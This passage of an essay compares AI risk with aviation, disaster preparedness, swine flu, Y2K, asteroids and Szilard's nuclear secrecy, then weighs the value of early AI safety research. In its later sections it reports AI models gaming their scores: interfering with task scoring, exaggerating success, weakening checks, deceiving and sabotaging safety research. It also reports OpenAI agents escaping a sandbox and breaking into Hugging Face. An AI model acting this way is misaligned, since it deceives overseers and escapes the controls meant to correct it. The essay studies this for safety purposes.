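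In October 1930, the year LeCun chose for his comparison, the British airship R101 crashed in France on its way to India, killing 48 of the 54 people on board. Britain then gave up its airship programme. In 1937 the German airship Hindenburg burned in New Jersey, which effectively ended passenger travel by large airship. How to make a hydrogen airship safe was a very good question in 1930, but people who compare AI with aviation talk about turbojets and leave out airships.

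Defenders can reply that engineers made technologies safe by repeatedly fixing what went wrong, even though there were far more ways to build a bad engine than a good one. On this view, the list of successes shows that this process works. That is a fair point and a better argument than the list alone, but the question remains whether people can repeat the process after the worst kind of AI failure.

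The survivorship objection removes one reason for thinking AI is safe, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. The history of airships is even somewhat reassuring, because people noticed the danger and stopped building them. LeCun expects the same with AI, and says in Taylor's report that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". For that to work, somebody has to find out that a design is unsafe before building it, which early safety research tries to do.

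### A million years, fifty years or the Moon

People also use early aviation to argue about dates. On 9 October 1903, the New York Times suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a real flying machine in one million to ten million years, and the Wrights flew 69 days later. The editorial appeared two days after one of Langley's machines had fallen into the Potomac, and it was partly a joke about how long birds had taken to evolve wings.

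Wilbur Wright had been nearly as wrong two years earlier. After a disappointing season with their 1901 glider, he told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. He recalled this in a 1908 speech and said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. Yudkowsky tells the story in his essay on fire alarms, alongside Fermi's mistake about uranium.

Such anecdotes are selected too. People remember the Times editorial because the Wrights flew that December, but few people remember sceptical editorials about inventions that never worked. Other people were too optimistic. In the 1840s the English inventors William Henson and John Stringfellow planned an airline with steam-powered aeroplanes, and the publicity showed their machine flying over distant countries. The first powered flight came about 60 years later. Wilbur's mistake shows that an expert can be badly wrong about two years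 before an invention, but not how often this happens, so nobody can use it to estimate the chance that today's sceptics are wrong about AI.

Wilbur made this mistake because he judged how far off success was by the performance of his latest machine, when what he lacked was a good way of measuring wings. The 1901 glider had performed badly partly because the brothers had relied on faulty data. That autumn they built the wind tunnel, and the glider they designed from its results flew well the next year. AI forecasters who judge by how badly today's systems fail at some task could make the same error, though a task could also stay hard for decades.

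The invention of the airplane was a surprise, but aircraft didn't matter greatly until the First World War, more than ten years after the first flight, because people had to build factories, train pilots and improve the machines. Governments that had ignored the Wrights in 1903 still had time to respond. AI companies, by contrast, can give a new model to millions of people within days, so a late forecast could do more harm.

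In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks uses flight to argue that human-level AI is very far away. He compares AI research from 1956 until deep learning, the method behind today's AI, to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects deep learning to change the world as much as aeroplanes did. But in his comparison human-level intelligence is on the Moon, which no improved aeroplane can reach. People will have to invent something like rockets, which work on different principles.

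He adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is that AI has to escape. The physics of rockets shows why this matters:

*gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after burning the fuel)*

Reaching orbit requires a speed gain of roughly 9 km per second. A rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 km per second must weigh about 20 times as much at launch as it does empty, so fuel must make up 95% of its launch weight. If the Earth had the same density but twice the diameter, the required speed gain would double, and the rocket would have to weigh about 400 times its empty weight at launch. Engineers might never have managed to build one. Human-level AI could likewise turn out to be too difficult to build.

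Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them. The analogy illustrates his view well but gives it little independent support. If nobody knows how strong the gravity is, it could be weak, and not knowing can't justify his confidence that the journey will take "a long, long time". The real history doesn't support him much either. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the rocket equation in 1903, months before the Wrights flew, and people walked on the Moon 66 years later. Tsiolkovsky's work was also very early preparation, and engineers still use it.

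A reader of Brooks's essay raised a different problem. There is nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon, but there are many useful kinds of AI between today's systems and human-level intelligence, and some of them could be dangerous or even transformative.

### Is it still "not yet invented"?

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, but his view has changed little. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but he says current systems don't come close to animals or humans in understanding the physical world or in planning. When someone at a 2026 summit in India asked him whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime, according to *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026).

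As evidence, he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) also reports his explanation that language models predict the next word, which works well for coding and mathematics, but that the real world is much less predictable than text.

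Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, thinks people who deny the progress are "in denial". In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says AI has advanced beyond what researchers expected and calls on companies to stop making it more capable. Zvi, in *AI #195*, a weekly AI news survey from November 2026, thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, though they might not.

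The two sides are partly talking about different machines. LeCun can still say that nobody has invented an AI that understands the physical world as well as a person does. But AI agents that can write software, work for long periods and break into another company's computers have existed for some time. Writing rules for these agents would mean regulating an existing industry, like writing rules for propeller airliners in 1925. And an AI that speeds up research enormously might depend more on skill in code and mathematics, which LeCun concedes AI has, than on the ability to drive.

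His own project makes "not yet invented" harder to defend as a reason to wait. AMI Labs is developing what he calls world models, which learn simplified descriptions of their surroundings that leave out unpredictable details. Given the current situation and a possible action, a world model predicts the next situation, and it can then search for a series of actions that leads to a chosen goal. With his hard-wired guardrails, the system would reject any plan it predicted would break a rule.

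LeCun's description is detailed enough for safety researchers to examine what could happen when the world model is wrong, for instance. A plan might follow every rule in the system's predictions but break one in reality, much as a glider could look sound according to the published tables but fly badly at Kitty Hawk. Researchers can test this now on small systems. If LeCun is right that world models are the way to human-level AI, he has described it in more detail than Whittle's patent described the Comet.

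LeCun still compares AI with jets, but the comparison has changed. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean report from the Seoul event, 박 (2026) reports that he said developing AI is safer than building jets if people set appropriate safety standards. He also said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and rule humanity. In 2023 he compared regulating AI to regulating an industry that didn't exist. Now his case for not worrying assumes there will be safety standards, which someone has to write.

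### What airlines do now

For most of the 20th century, aviation safety worked much as Zuckerberg described. Higgins gives the example of pilots who forgot to lower the landing gear. After enough accidents, manufacturers installed a warning system. He considers this a very harmful way to learn.

In 1997, American airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to find dangers before they caused accidents. The members agreed to share their data and not to compete on safety. Aircraft record thousands of measurements on every flight, and analysts study ordinary flights as well as crashes. They might notice, for example, that planes are approaching one runway too fast, and correct this before a plane misses the runway. Aviation workers can also report mistakes anonymously and without punishment.

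Higgins thinks AI companies resemble the early aviation industry because each company works on safety mostly alone and reacts after something has gone wrong. He suggests a similar body for AI, to which companies would send data about failures. Users could press a button to report a dangerous answer to both the company and that body.

The proposal is well suited to early preparation because it doesn't depend on knowing what form transformative AI will take, it costs little, and companies can begin with the systems they already sell. It would be least useful for the failures that cause the greatest worry, such as an AI concealing its behaviour. Airlines can learn from millions of flights because the causes of a crash usually also produce near misses, but such an AI would leave few near misses to report. AI companies may also be less willing than airlines to share reports, since a description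 of how an AI escaped its sandbox could help a rival or an attacker.

Sharing information about the break-in at Hugging Face would probably be worth that risk. If the sandbox was as badly designed as LeCun says, other companies could check their own sandboxes for the same gaps now, without waiting for human-level AI.

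## How early preparation turned out in other fields

Aviation is easy to learn from because investigators can examine the wreckage of crashes and airlines record how many flights they make. Preparing for rare events produces much less evidence. If a town raises its river bank and the streets stay dry, the residents can't tell whether the higher bank prevented a flood or the river never rose enough to cause one.

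Suppose officials prepare for 100 threats, 30 of which would have become disasters without preparation, and they prevent 24 of those 30. The public sees six disasters and 94 threats that came to nothing. Only about a quarter of the 94 were successes, and from outside they look the same as the 70 false alarms, so people could easily conclude that these very good officials were wasting money.

The cases people remember are also a biased sample, because disasters that catch everyone unprepared get official inquiries, while people rarely write about preparations for concerns that were later forgotten. AI Impacts has looked for past efforts that resemble early work on AI risk, to learn whether they succeeded and, if not, how they failed. It has started with the easier question of how closely each effort resembles that work.

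### Floods, storms and fires

The best figures come from ordinary disasters, which happen often enough to be studied statistically. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training, with later damage in more than 3,000 American counties. They tracked changes in each county's damage over time and adjusted for nationwide changes. When a county received 1% more preparedness money over two presidential election cycles, it suffered about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle.

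A 1% increase in preparedness spending reduced damage by only 0.105%, but damage was far larger than spending. The increase came to $6.7 million, and the reduction came to $49.4 million out of average damage of $47 billion. Each extra dollar therefore avoided about $7.37 of damage within one cycle. Counting later cycles too, with 4% interest and 6% annual wear on whatever the money had built, raises the estimate to about $15.

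The standard error of the $7.37 estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13. Counties also tend to get more of this money after a disaster, and milder years usually follow a few terrible ones whatever counties build, so some of the apparent benefit may not come from the spending. Allowing for past damage and relief payments cut the estimated effect by about a fifth. The $7.37 is also an average, so if officials fund the most urgent projects first, an additional dollar will do less good than the average suggests.

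Even at the low end of the range, preparedness paid for itself, but from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $195 million a year on it, compared with $3.05 billion on relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that the president's party gained one vote for about every $27,000 spent on relief, but they detected no gain from spending on preparedness. They suggest this may be because voters can't see the damage that preparedness prevents. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters. The government cancelled the programme on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle in February 2001, and people later credited the programme with limiting the damage.

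These results are good evidence that preparing for floods works. They are much weaker evidence about preparing for an event that has never happened, because the engineers knew what a flood was and roughly where the next one would occur.

### Swine flu in 1976

Early in 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Laboratory tests showed he had swine flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes what officials knew by March. Scientists believed a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people, and nobody under 50 had antibodies from an earlier infection. As many as 500 recruits had apparently caught the virus from one another. But only thirteen were known to have fallen ill, and nobody could find the virus spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

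The warning came early enough to make a vaccine before the next flu season if manufacturers started quickly. They grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the year's normal batch. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that farmers were about to slaughter the roosters, as they did every year, which would have stopped production for several months. David Sencer, then head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed making enough vaccine to offer it to the entire population. One member of his advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine and store it instead. President Gerald Ford chose Sencer's plan.

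The US swine flu programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Doctors then began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system damages nerves, sometimes causing paralysis, among vaccinated people. Early figures suggested that it was about seven times as common among them, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, and officials stopped the vaccinations on 16 December. CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* puts the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. Most patients recover fully. People filed almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits against the government, according to *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

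Sencer lost his job, but he and Millar still think the government was right to put protection first, because overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. Kilbourne's *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* also defends vaccinating at once. Kilbourne, a flu expert, had predicted a pandemic in the New York Times the day after the laboratory identified the virus.

Neustadt and Fineberg's criticism of Sencer is stronger than one based on hindsight. In *Reflections*, a later chapter of their study, they argue that he should have separated the decision to make vaccine from the decision to inject it. The eggs needed for production set a deadline of weeks for the first decision, but the second had no such deadline. Officials could have announced that vaccination would begin after a second outbreak of a certain size. Sceptical state officials claimed afterwards that they could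 have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months of such an outbreak.

Storing the vaccine would have avoided the side effect and the damage to public trust, but it would not have saved much money. Of the $135 million that Congress provided, CDC set aside $100 million for buying the vaccine, according to GAO's *Answers to Questions Regarding Swine Flu Program* (1977).

Whether that was worth the delay depends on how likely a pandemic was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic would kill 100,000 Americans, and that vaccinating in advance would save 50,000 of them while vaccinating after a second outbreak would save 30,000. If one in twenty of the Guillain-Barré patients died, vaccinating in advance would kill about 22 people. It would still save more lives overall than waiting if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly one in 900. At a 2% chance, it would save about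 400 more lives on average. But if the programme's failure made people refuse vaccines later, and there was a 10% chance that this would cause 5,000 deaths in another pandemic, the expected 500 deaths would outweigh the gain. Nobody has measured that loss, so the insiders' position is easier to defend than the programme's reputation suggests.

The way they handled the odds is harder to defend. Sencer and the assistant health secretary, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. As a result, Ford had no way to tell in July, after months without a new case, that the argument for mass vaccination had weakened. In the spring, a committee member had asked what evidence would make them change course, but he never got an answer.

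### Coronaviruses before Covid-19

Coronavirus research is probably the best example of specific preparation that paid off against something nobody had foreseen exactly. Two dangerous coronaviruses had already infected people, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012. Researchers studied the spike, the protein these viruses use to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and a vaccine works better if it trains the immune system on the earlier shape, but the protein tends to spring into the later one.

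Replacing two neighbouring amino acids in a coronavirus's spike protein with proline, a stiff amino acid, holds the spike in its initial shape. *Domains and Functions of Spike Protein in SARS-Cov-2* traces this technique to studies of MERS and of HKU1, another human coronavirus. When SARS-CoV-2 appeared, vaccine designers made the same change at the matching place in its spike, and both the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines use it. Moderna gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March 2020, 66 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic code. After SARS, American government researchers had taken about 20 months to reach the same stage.

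So earlier work saved at most about 18 months at this stage, and not all of that saving came from the coronavirus research. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* stresses vaccine platforms, which let a manufacturer make many different vaccines by much the same process and so are general-purpose preparation, at least within medicine. The Oxford vaccine used a platform that its developers had already tried against MERS. The proline change helped, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for a successful vaccine. British regulators authorised the Oxford vaccine in December 2020 although it didn't include the two prolines, while the German company CureVac included them and its vaccine was less than 50% effective.

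The virus behind the 2020 pandemic also turned out to be a fairly easy target for a vaccine. *Pandemics and the English Language* points out that equally able scientists have worked on HIV for almost 40 years without finding a clearly effective vaccine. If the pandemic virus had been like HIV, people might now remember the same years of preparation as a failure.

The coronavirus work had failures too. A team in Texas had a candidate SARS vaccine ready by 2016 but couldn't find the money to test it in people, because SARS had disappeared. Funding has remained insecure even after success. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer make. *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues, 2026) warns that greater scrutiny of such research could threaten decades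 of progress.

### The year 2000

The year 2000 computer problem had the most precise date of any threat in this group. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so after midnight on 31 December 1999 they might treat 2000 as 1900. Nobody knew which programs would fail or how badly. The programmer Bob Bemer had published warnings in the 1970s, when the change would have been cheap, but most organisations waited until the 1990s to act. Some small failures came early. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

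American businesses and government agencies spent about $100 billion on the Y2K computer problem, by the Commerce Department's estimate. Very little went wrong. A ground station that handled pictures from American spy satellites failed for several hours, and a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia did far less than other countries to prepare for the Y2K bug and hardly suffered more. The Australian economist John Quiggin made this argument and added that many small businesses and schools had also done little and been fine. He thought people should have fixed the critical systems in advance and the rest only if they failed.

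Defenders of the spending reply that Italy and Russia depended less on computers, and that latecomers could install corrected software that American customers had already paid for. This is plausible, especially for Russia. It is a weaker explanation for small American firms, which used the same computers as everyone else, although they too received the corrected software. The comparison therefore can't show what would have happened if nobody had prepared, but it is decent evidence that the last part of the spending achieved little.

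Both sides can be right about different programs. Suppose checking a program in advance costs $10,000 and dealing with a failure costs $100,000. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 10%, which it probably wasn't for a school's timetable. If the failure of a bank's payment system would cost $10 million, checking is worthwhile at any chance above 0.1%. Waiting would also have been riskier if thousands of companies had needed the same programmers in the first week of January.

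### Asteroids

Governments have mostly paid to search for dangerous asteroids first and left the more expensive work until they need it. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe. It met the goal a few years late and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next century. As late as 2009 the search cost about $4 million a year. In 2005 Congress also asked NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half.

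Asteroid monitoring has failed at least once. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. It came from the direction of the Sun, and no telescope detected it beforehand.

NASA has also tested a way of deflecting an asteroid, without waiting for one to threaten the Earth. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. NASA had defined success as changing the time of each orbit by at least 73 seconds, and the change was about 32 minutes. The mission cost roughly $325 million. Engineers now know much more about how hard such a collision pushes an asteroid, though the mission didn't produce a defence that is ready to launch.

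The people running the system soon faced a real decision. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres across that might hit the Earth in December 2032. NASA's estimate of the chance of impact reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell below 0.01% within a week.

Careful measurement often makes an estimated risk rise and then fall, as it did here, though the change looked like a panic followed by a correction. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1.2 million km long, with the Earth somewhere on it. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better measurements then shorten the line to 410,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. The next improvement usually shortens the line enough to exclude the Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

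The response followed rules set in advance. An international network of observatories had agreed to issue a warning whenever an object more than 10 metres across had more than a 1% chance of impact, and it issued one in January. The space agencies, which had their own threshold for studying a deflection mission, met and decided to wait for more observations before recommending one.

Waiting a few months to learn more about the asteroid 2024 YR4 made little difference, because almost eight years remained before it might hit. Waiting longer could have been a problem, because the asteroid was moving away and would soon be too faint to see until 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 3% when it disappeared, governments would have had to choose between starting a mission that would probably be unnecessary and losing more than three years. Stuart Russell's hypothetical asteroid doesn't pose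 that choice, because it is certain to hit.

### Szilard's secrets

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard faced a much vaguer threat. In London in 1933, he realised that if an atom released two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it, the reaction could spread from atom to atom and release enormous energy. He feared that Germany would build a bomb this way. By 1934 he had applied for a patent on the idea, and AI Impacts notes that by 1936 he had persuaded the British military to accept the patent and keep it secret.

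MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a 72-page study in which Katja Grace examined whether Szilard had foreseen the danger and reduced it. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on risks from advanced AI and wanted to learn from the episode. Grace confirms that he foresaw a great deal, including the power of the bomb and its importance in a war with Germany. His patent is harder to explain, because patents normally make inventions public. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, she asked a historian of nuclear secrecy how it was supposed to help. She concludes that Szilard may have wanted the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but that it did neither.

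The patent contained little that needed to be kept secret, because Szilard didn't know which element would sustain the reaction, and his experiments with several elements had failed. In December 1938 he wrote to the British navy that it no longer needed to keep the patent secret. Weeks later he heard that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he hurriedly withdrew the letter.

By early 1939 Leo Szilard had something definite to keep secret, and he asked physicists in America and France not to publish their measurements of how many neutrons uranium released. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but the plan failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. He published his results that spring, and several governments took notice.

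A second attempt at secrecy went better. From 1940, American journals held back sensitive papers, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, who had tested less pure graphite, chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because some Germans suspected that impurities had affected the tests, and officials may have thought heavy water was cheaper. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that the project was so far behind for other reasons that this may have made little difference.

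Szilard also persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939, a letter that Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* credits with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. If so, helping to create an American bomb was his most effective step against a German one. Grace is more doubtful, because the letter produced only a small committee and she finds little sign that it caused the later acceleration of the American bomb project.

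### Time to act and what to act on

| Case | Warning time | Lead time | Kind of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, storms and fires | Days or less for each event, but long records of where they happen | Years for flood defences | Mostly specific to a known hazard |
| Swine flu | Several months before the next flu season | About six months to make the vaccine, then perhaps two to give it | Specific to one virus |
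| Covid-19 | Weeks | Years of research, then about 11 months for the vaccine | Specific to a family of viruses, with general-purpose platforms |
| Year 2000 problem | Decades, with an exact date | Several years for a large organisation | Specific to one fault |
| Asteroids | Years if a telescope finds the object, otherwise none | Several years for a deflection mission | Watching serves for any asteroid; a mission serves for one |
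| Nuclear weapons | Almost 12 years from Szilard's idea to the first bomb | Months to agree on secrecy, if everyone would agree | Restriction on publishing |

Six hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, but they show that anyone who waited for a clear warning would often have started the slowest part of the work too late. For example, a vaccine developer who began studying coronavirus spike proteins in January 2020 would have had to do several years of research during the pandemic.

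However, the specific work that proved useful concerned threats that people had already met in some form. The virus that causes Covid-19 was new, but laboratories had studied other coronaviruses for years. Szilard was right about the bomb, but he had nothing similar to study and couldn't say what to keep secret until someone else discovered fission. Early research on transformative AI is more like the coronavirus work if such AI grows out of today's systems, and more like Szilard's work in 1934 if it depends on a discovery nobody has made.

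The 1976 swine flu outbreak and the asteroid 2024 YR4 both initially posed a small chance of disaster. Astronomers made more observations and had agreed beforehand which impact probabilities would lead to which actions, so they could stop at almost no cost. Flu officials committed themselves to the whole programme in March, without estimating the probability of a pandemic or agreeing what evidence would trigger each step. A government could likewise test AI systems regularly, but it couldn't calculate the probability of catastrophe from the results as astronomers can calculate the probability of an impact from an orbit. It would have to base each step on the test results themselves, as if-then commitments do.

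## What early work on AI safety was worth

Before about 2020, AI safety researchers were writing about systems that nobody had built, and critics told them it was too early to say anything useful. Some of those systems now exist, so we can compare the early work with what followed.

Even people in the field knew that their reasoning was loose. Shlegeris (2020), then at MIRI, admits in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk to Stanford students, that the argument that first persuaded him as a teenager left many questions open. He says you wouldn't want to build a car on reasoning like that. For example, the argument left out price. An AI that could do a person's intellectual work for $500,000 an hour would hardly change the world, while the same AI at $10 an hour would change it enormously. The argument also left out the chance that some other upheaval would come first.

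### Cheating on the test

In 2015 Alexander thought that a machine might seize control of its own reward, and that the main protection was that most programs weren't clever enough to do so. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that an AI as intelligent as a dog wouldn't learn to do it and even a human-level one might not, but a superintelligence would.

A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described a more ordinary version of the problem, using an office-cleaning robot. If engineers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. If they reward it for cleaning up, it may make a mess to have more to clean. If they notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. This is usually called reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common as AI systems grew more complex,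 because a complex system has more ways to score well without doing the work.

AI models now regularly game their scores. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems independently of the companies that build them, has found this in models from several developers. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes models that interfered with the scoring of a task instead of completing it. An early version of OpenAI's o3 did so in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans was what the user wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. Older programs gamed their scores because they had no representation of what people wanted, but that explanation doesn't fit a model that can identify its own plan as unwanted.

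The behaviour also occurs outside tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, cites an analysis of real programming sessions in which AI agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Cotra, who helped investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, concludes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that most of the agents involved were trying to find out how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

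The early writers were right about the kind of failure, but Alexander was wrong about the order of events. Reward hacking appeared in systems that are far below superintelligence and that people can still switch off and study. It is also milder than what he described. The models tampered with test scores, and METR points out that they receive no reward for those scores, so it takes the cheating as evidence of habits they learned in training. Amodei and colleagues' forecast has held up only in part. Rogero finds that the cheating has become more sophisticated, but studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often.

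The forecast also required less imagination than it may seem to, because by 2016 researchers already had real examples of the fault. An evolutionary program meant to design a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer. Game-playing systems had won by exploiting glitches. Amodei and colleagues were extending a known fault to future machines, much as vaccine researchers worked from SARS and MERS, which is probably why they did better than people who had no examples to work from.

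Amodei and colleagues foresaw the problem but did not solve it. They suggested several remedies, such as leaving a few tempting weaknesses in a system on purpose, watching them, and stopping the AI if it exploited one. Another was sandboxing, though they warned that careful engineering wouldn't catch every flaw. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, and Rogero reports that nobody has found a remedy that keeps working as AI becomes more capable.

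### Learning what people prefer

The early safety idea that engineers have used most came from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It deals with tasks for which nobody can write down a good measure of success. A person watches two clips of an AI at work, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, gives each clip a score and adjusts its scores until they predict the person's choices:

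*chance that the person prefers clip A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))*

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip A is 73%. Chess ratings work in a similar way. The AI then trains to raise its predicted score, and the person judges new clips as the AI's behaviour changes.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. When people made all their comparisons at the start, an AI playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

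Christiano and colleagues argued that the work would help people tell an AI what they really wanted, which addressed the worry about misaligned goals, and would make reinforcement learning useful for many more tasks. They were right about both. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger. The smaller model also gave fewer false answers. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, released that November.

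Some people in AI safety regard the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a mistake, because the method turned an awkward research tool into a product that millions of people wanted, and its success brought money and competitors into the field. In a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano replied that researchers have to get simple methods working before they can study harder problems, and that holding RLHF back would mostly have led to faster progress later.

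His own paper offers some evidence that others would have developed the method without him. It cites more than a dozen earlier studies of learning from human ratings or rankings, and describes its main contribution as making the approach work on a much larger scale. Another team would probably have done the same within a few years. If so, the early work deserves less credit for improving chatbots' behavior and less blame for making them popular.

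Training with human feedback makes AI safer, but only to a limited extent. In an experiment by Anthropic that Rogero describes, a model that had learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. The method also gives an AI a new score to game, the judge's approval. In one early case, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that the person watching thought it had picked the ball up. Human feedback seems to work best where people can easily see whether an answer is good, but safety researchers worry most about other cases.

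### Mathematics in search of a machine

MIRI spent much of the 2010s on the mathematics of ideal reasoning, which engineers have hardly used. One subject was decision theory, the study of what makes one choice better than another, for example when an AI has to deal with exact copies of itself, whose choices will always match its own. Another subject was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can't be used to work out how confident to be about a mathematical claim that nobody has proved yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a procedure for assigning probabilities to such claims, but the procedure is far too slow for practical use.

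Scott Alexander explained on Slate Star Codex that an AI that always maximised expected value could be controlled by anyone who threatened it with a large enough punishment, even if the threat wasn't credible. This is a version of Pascal's mugging. The danger hasn't appeared in that form, because language models learn from text and feedback and don't calculate the expected value of each action.

In a strategy update in January 2024, MIRI said that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and that it would concentrate on influencing policy and public opinion. Later that year its mathematical team left to continue independently. MIRI was judging how little time remained, and didn't claim that the theorems were wrong. The research is a clear case of what Ord calls nearsightedness, because it assumed that decades of theory would come before the first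 powerful machines, and companies built those machines without the theory.

Hanson was less critical of this research on decision theory than of most early work on AI risk. He told AI Impacts that the field had been stuck and that people worried about AI had pushed it in new directions. He thought this might justify having as many as 100 researchers work on it, whether or not it helped with AI.

The institute also trained people who went on to other work. Shlegeris later helped found Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. One Redwood researcher took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Ord would count training people as growth, the kind of early work he expected to be most valuable.

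### Did the warnings start the race?

A more serious charge is that the early warnings helped create the companies that are now racing to build transformative AI. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

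Altman may have been teasing a man who wanted OpenAI to stop, but other evidence supports the claim. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI a few years later, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. The two research papers on reward hacking and human preferences had ten authors between them, five of whom had founded or would later found OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

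The usual reply is that the race would have happened anyway. Image recognition improved dramatically in 2012, Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the Google researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, were trying to improve translation. Even without the warnings, someone would probably have built such systems, perhaps a year or two later.

Speeding up AI development even slightly could cancel the benefit of early safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early work cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, and that each further year of research before transformative AI arrives cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. If the researchers' warnings brought AI forward by one year, the risk would return to 10%. If they brought it forward by two years, the risk would be about 11%, slightly higher than if the early work had never been done.

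Defenders can also argue that if there has to be a race, it is better if the people running it have read the warnings. That is plausible, since these companies employ many safety researchers and publish some of their own failures. But Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause when keeping it became a competitive disadvantage, so the founders' original worries may have less influence each year.

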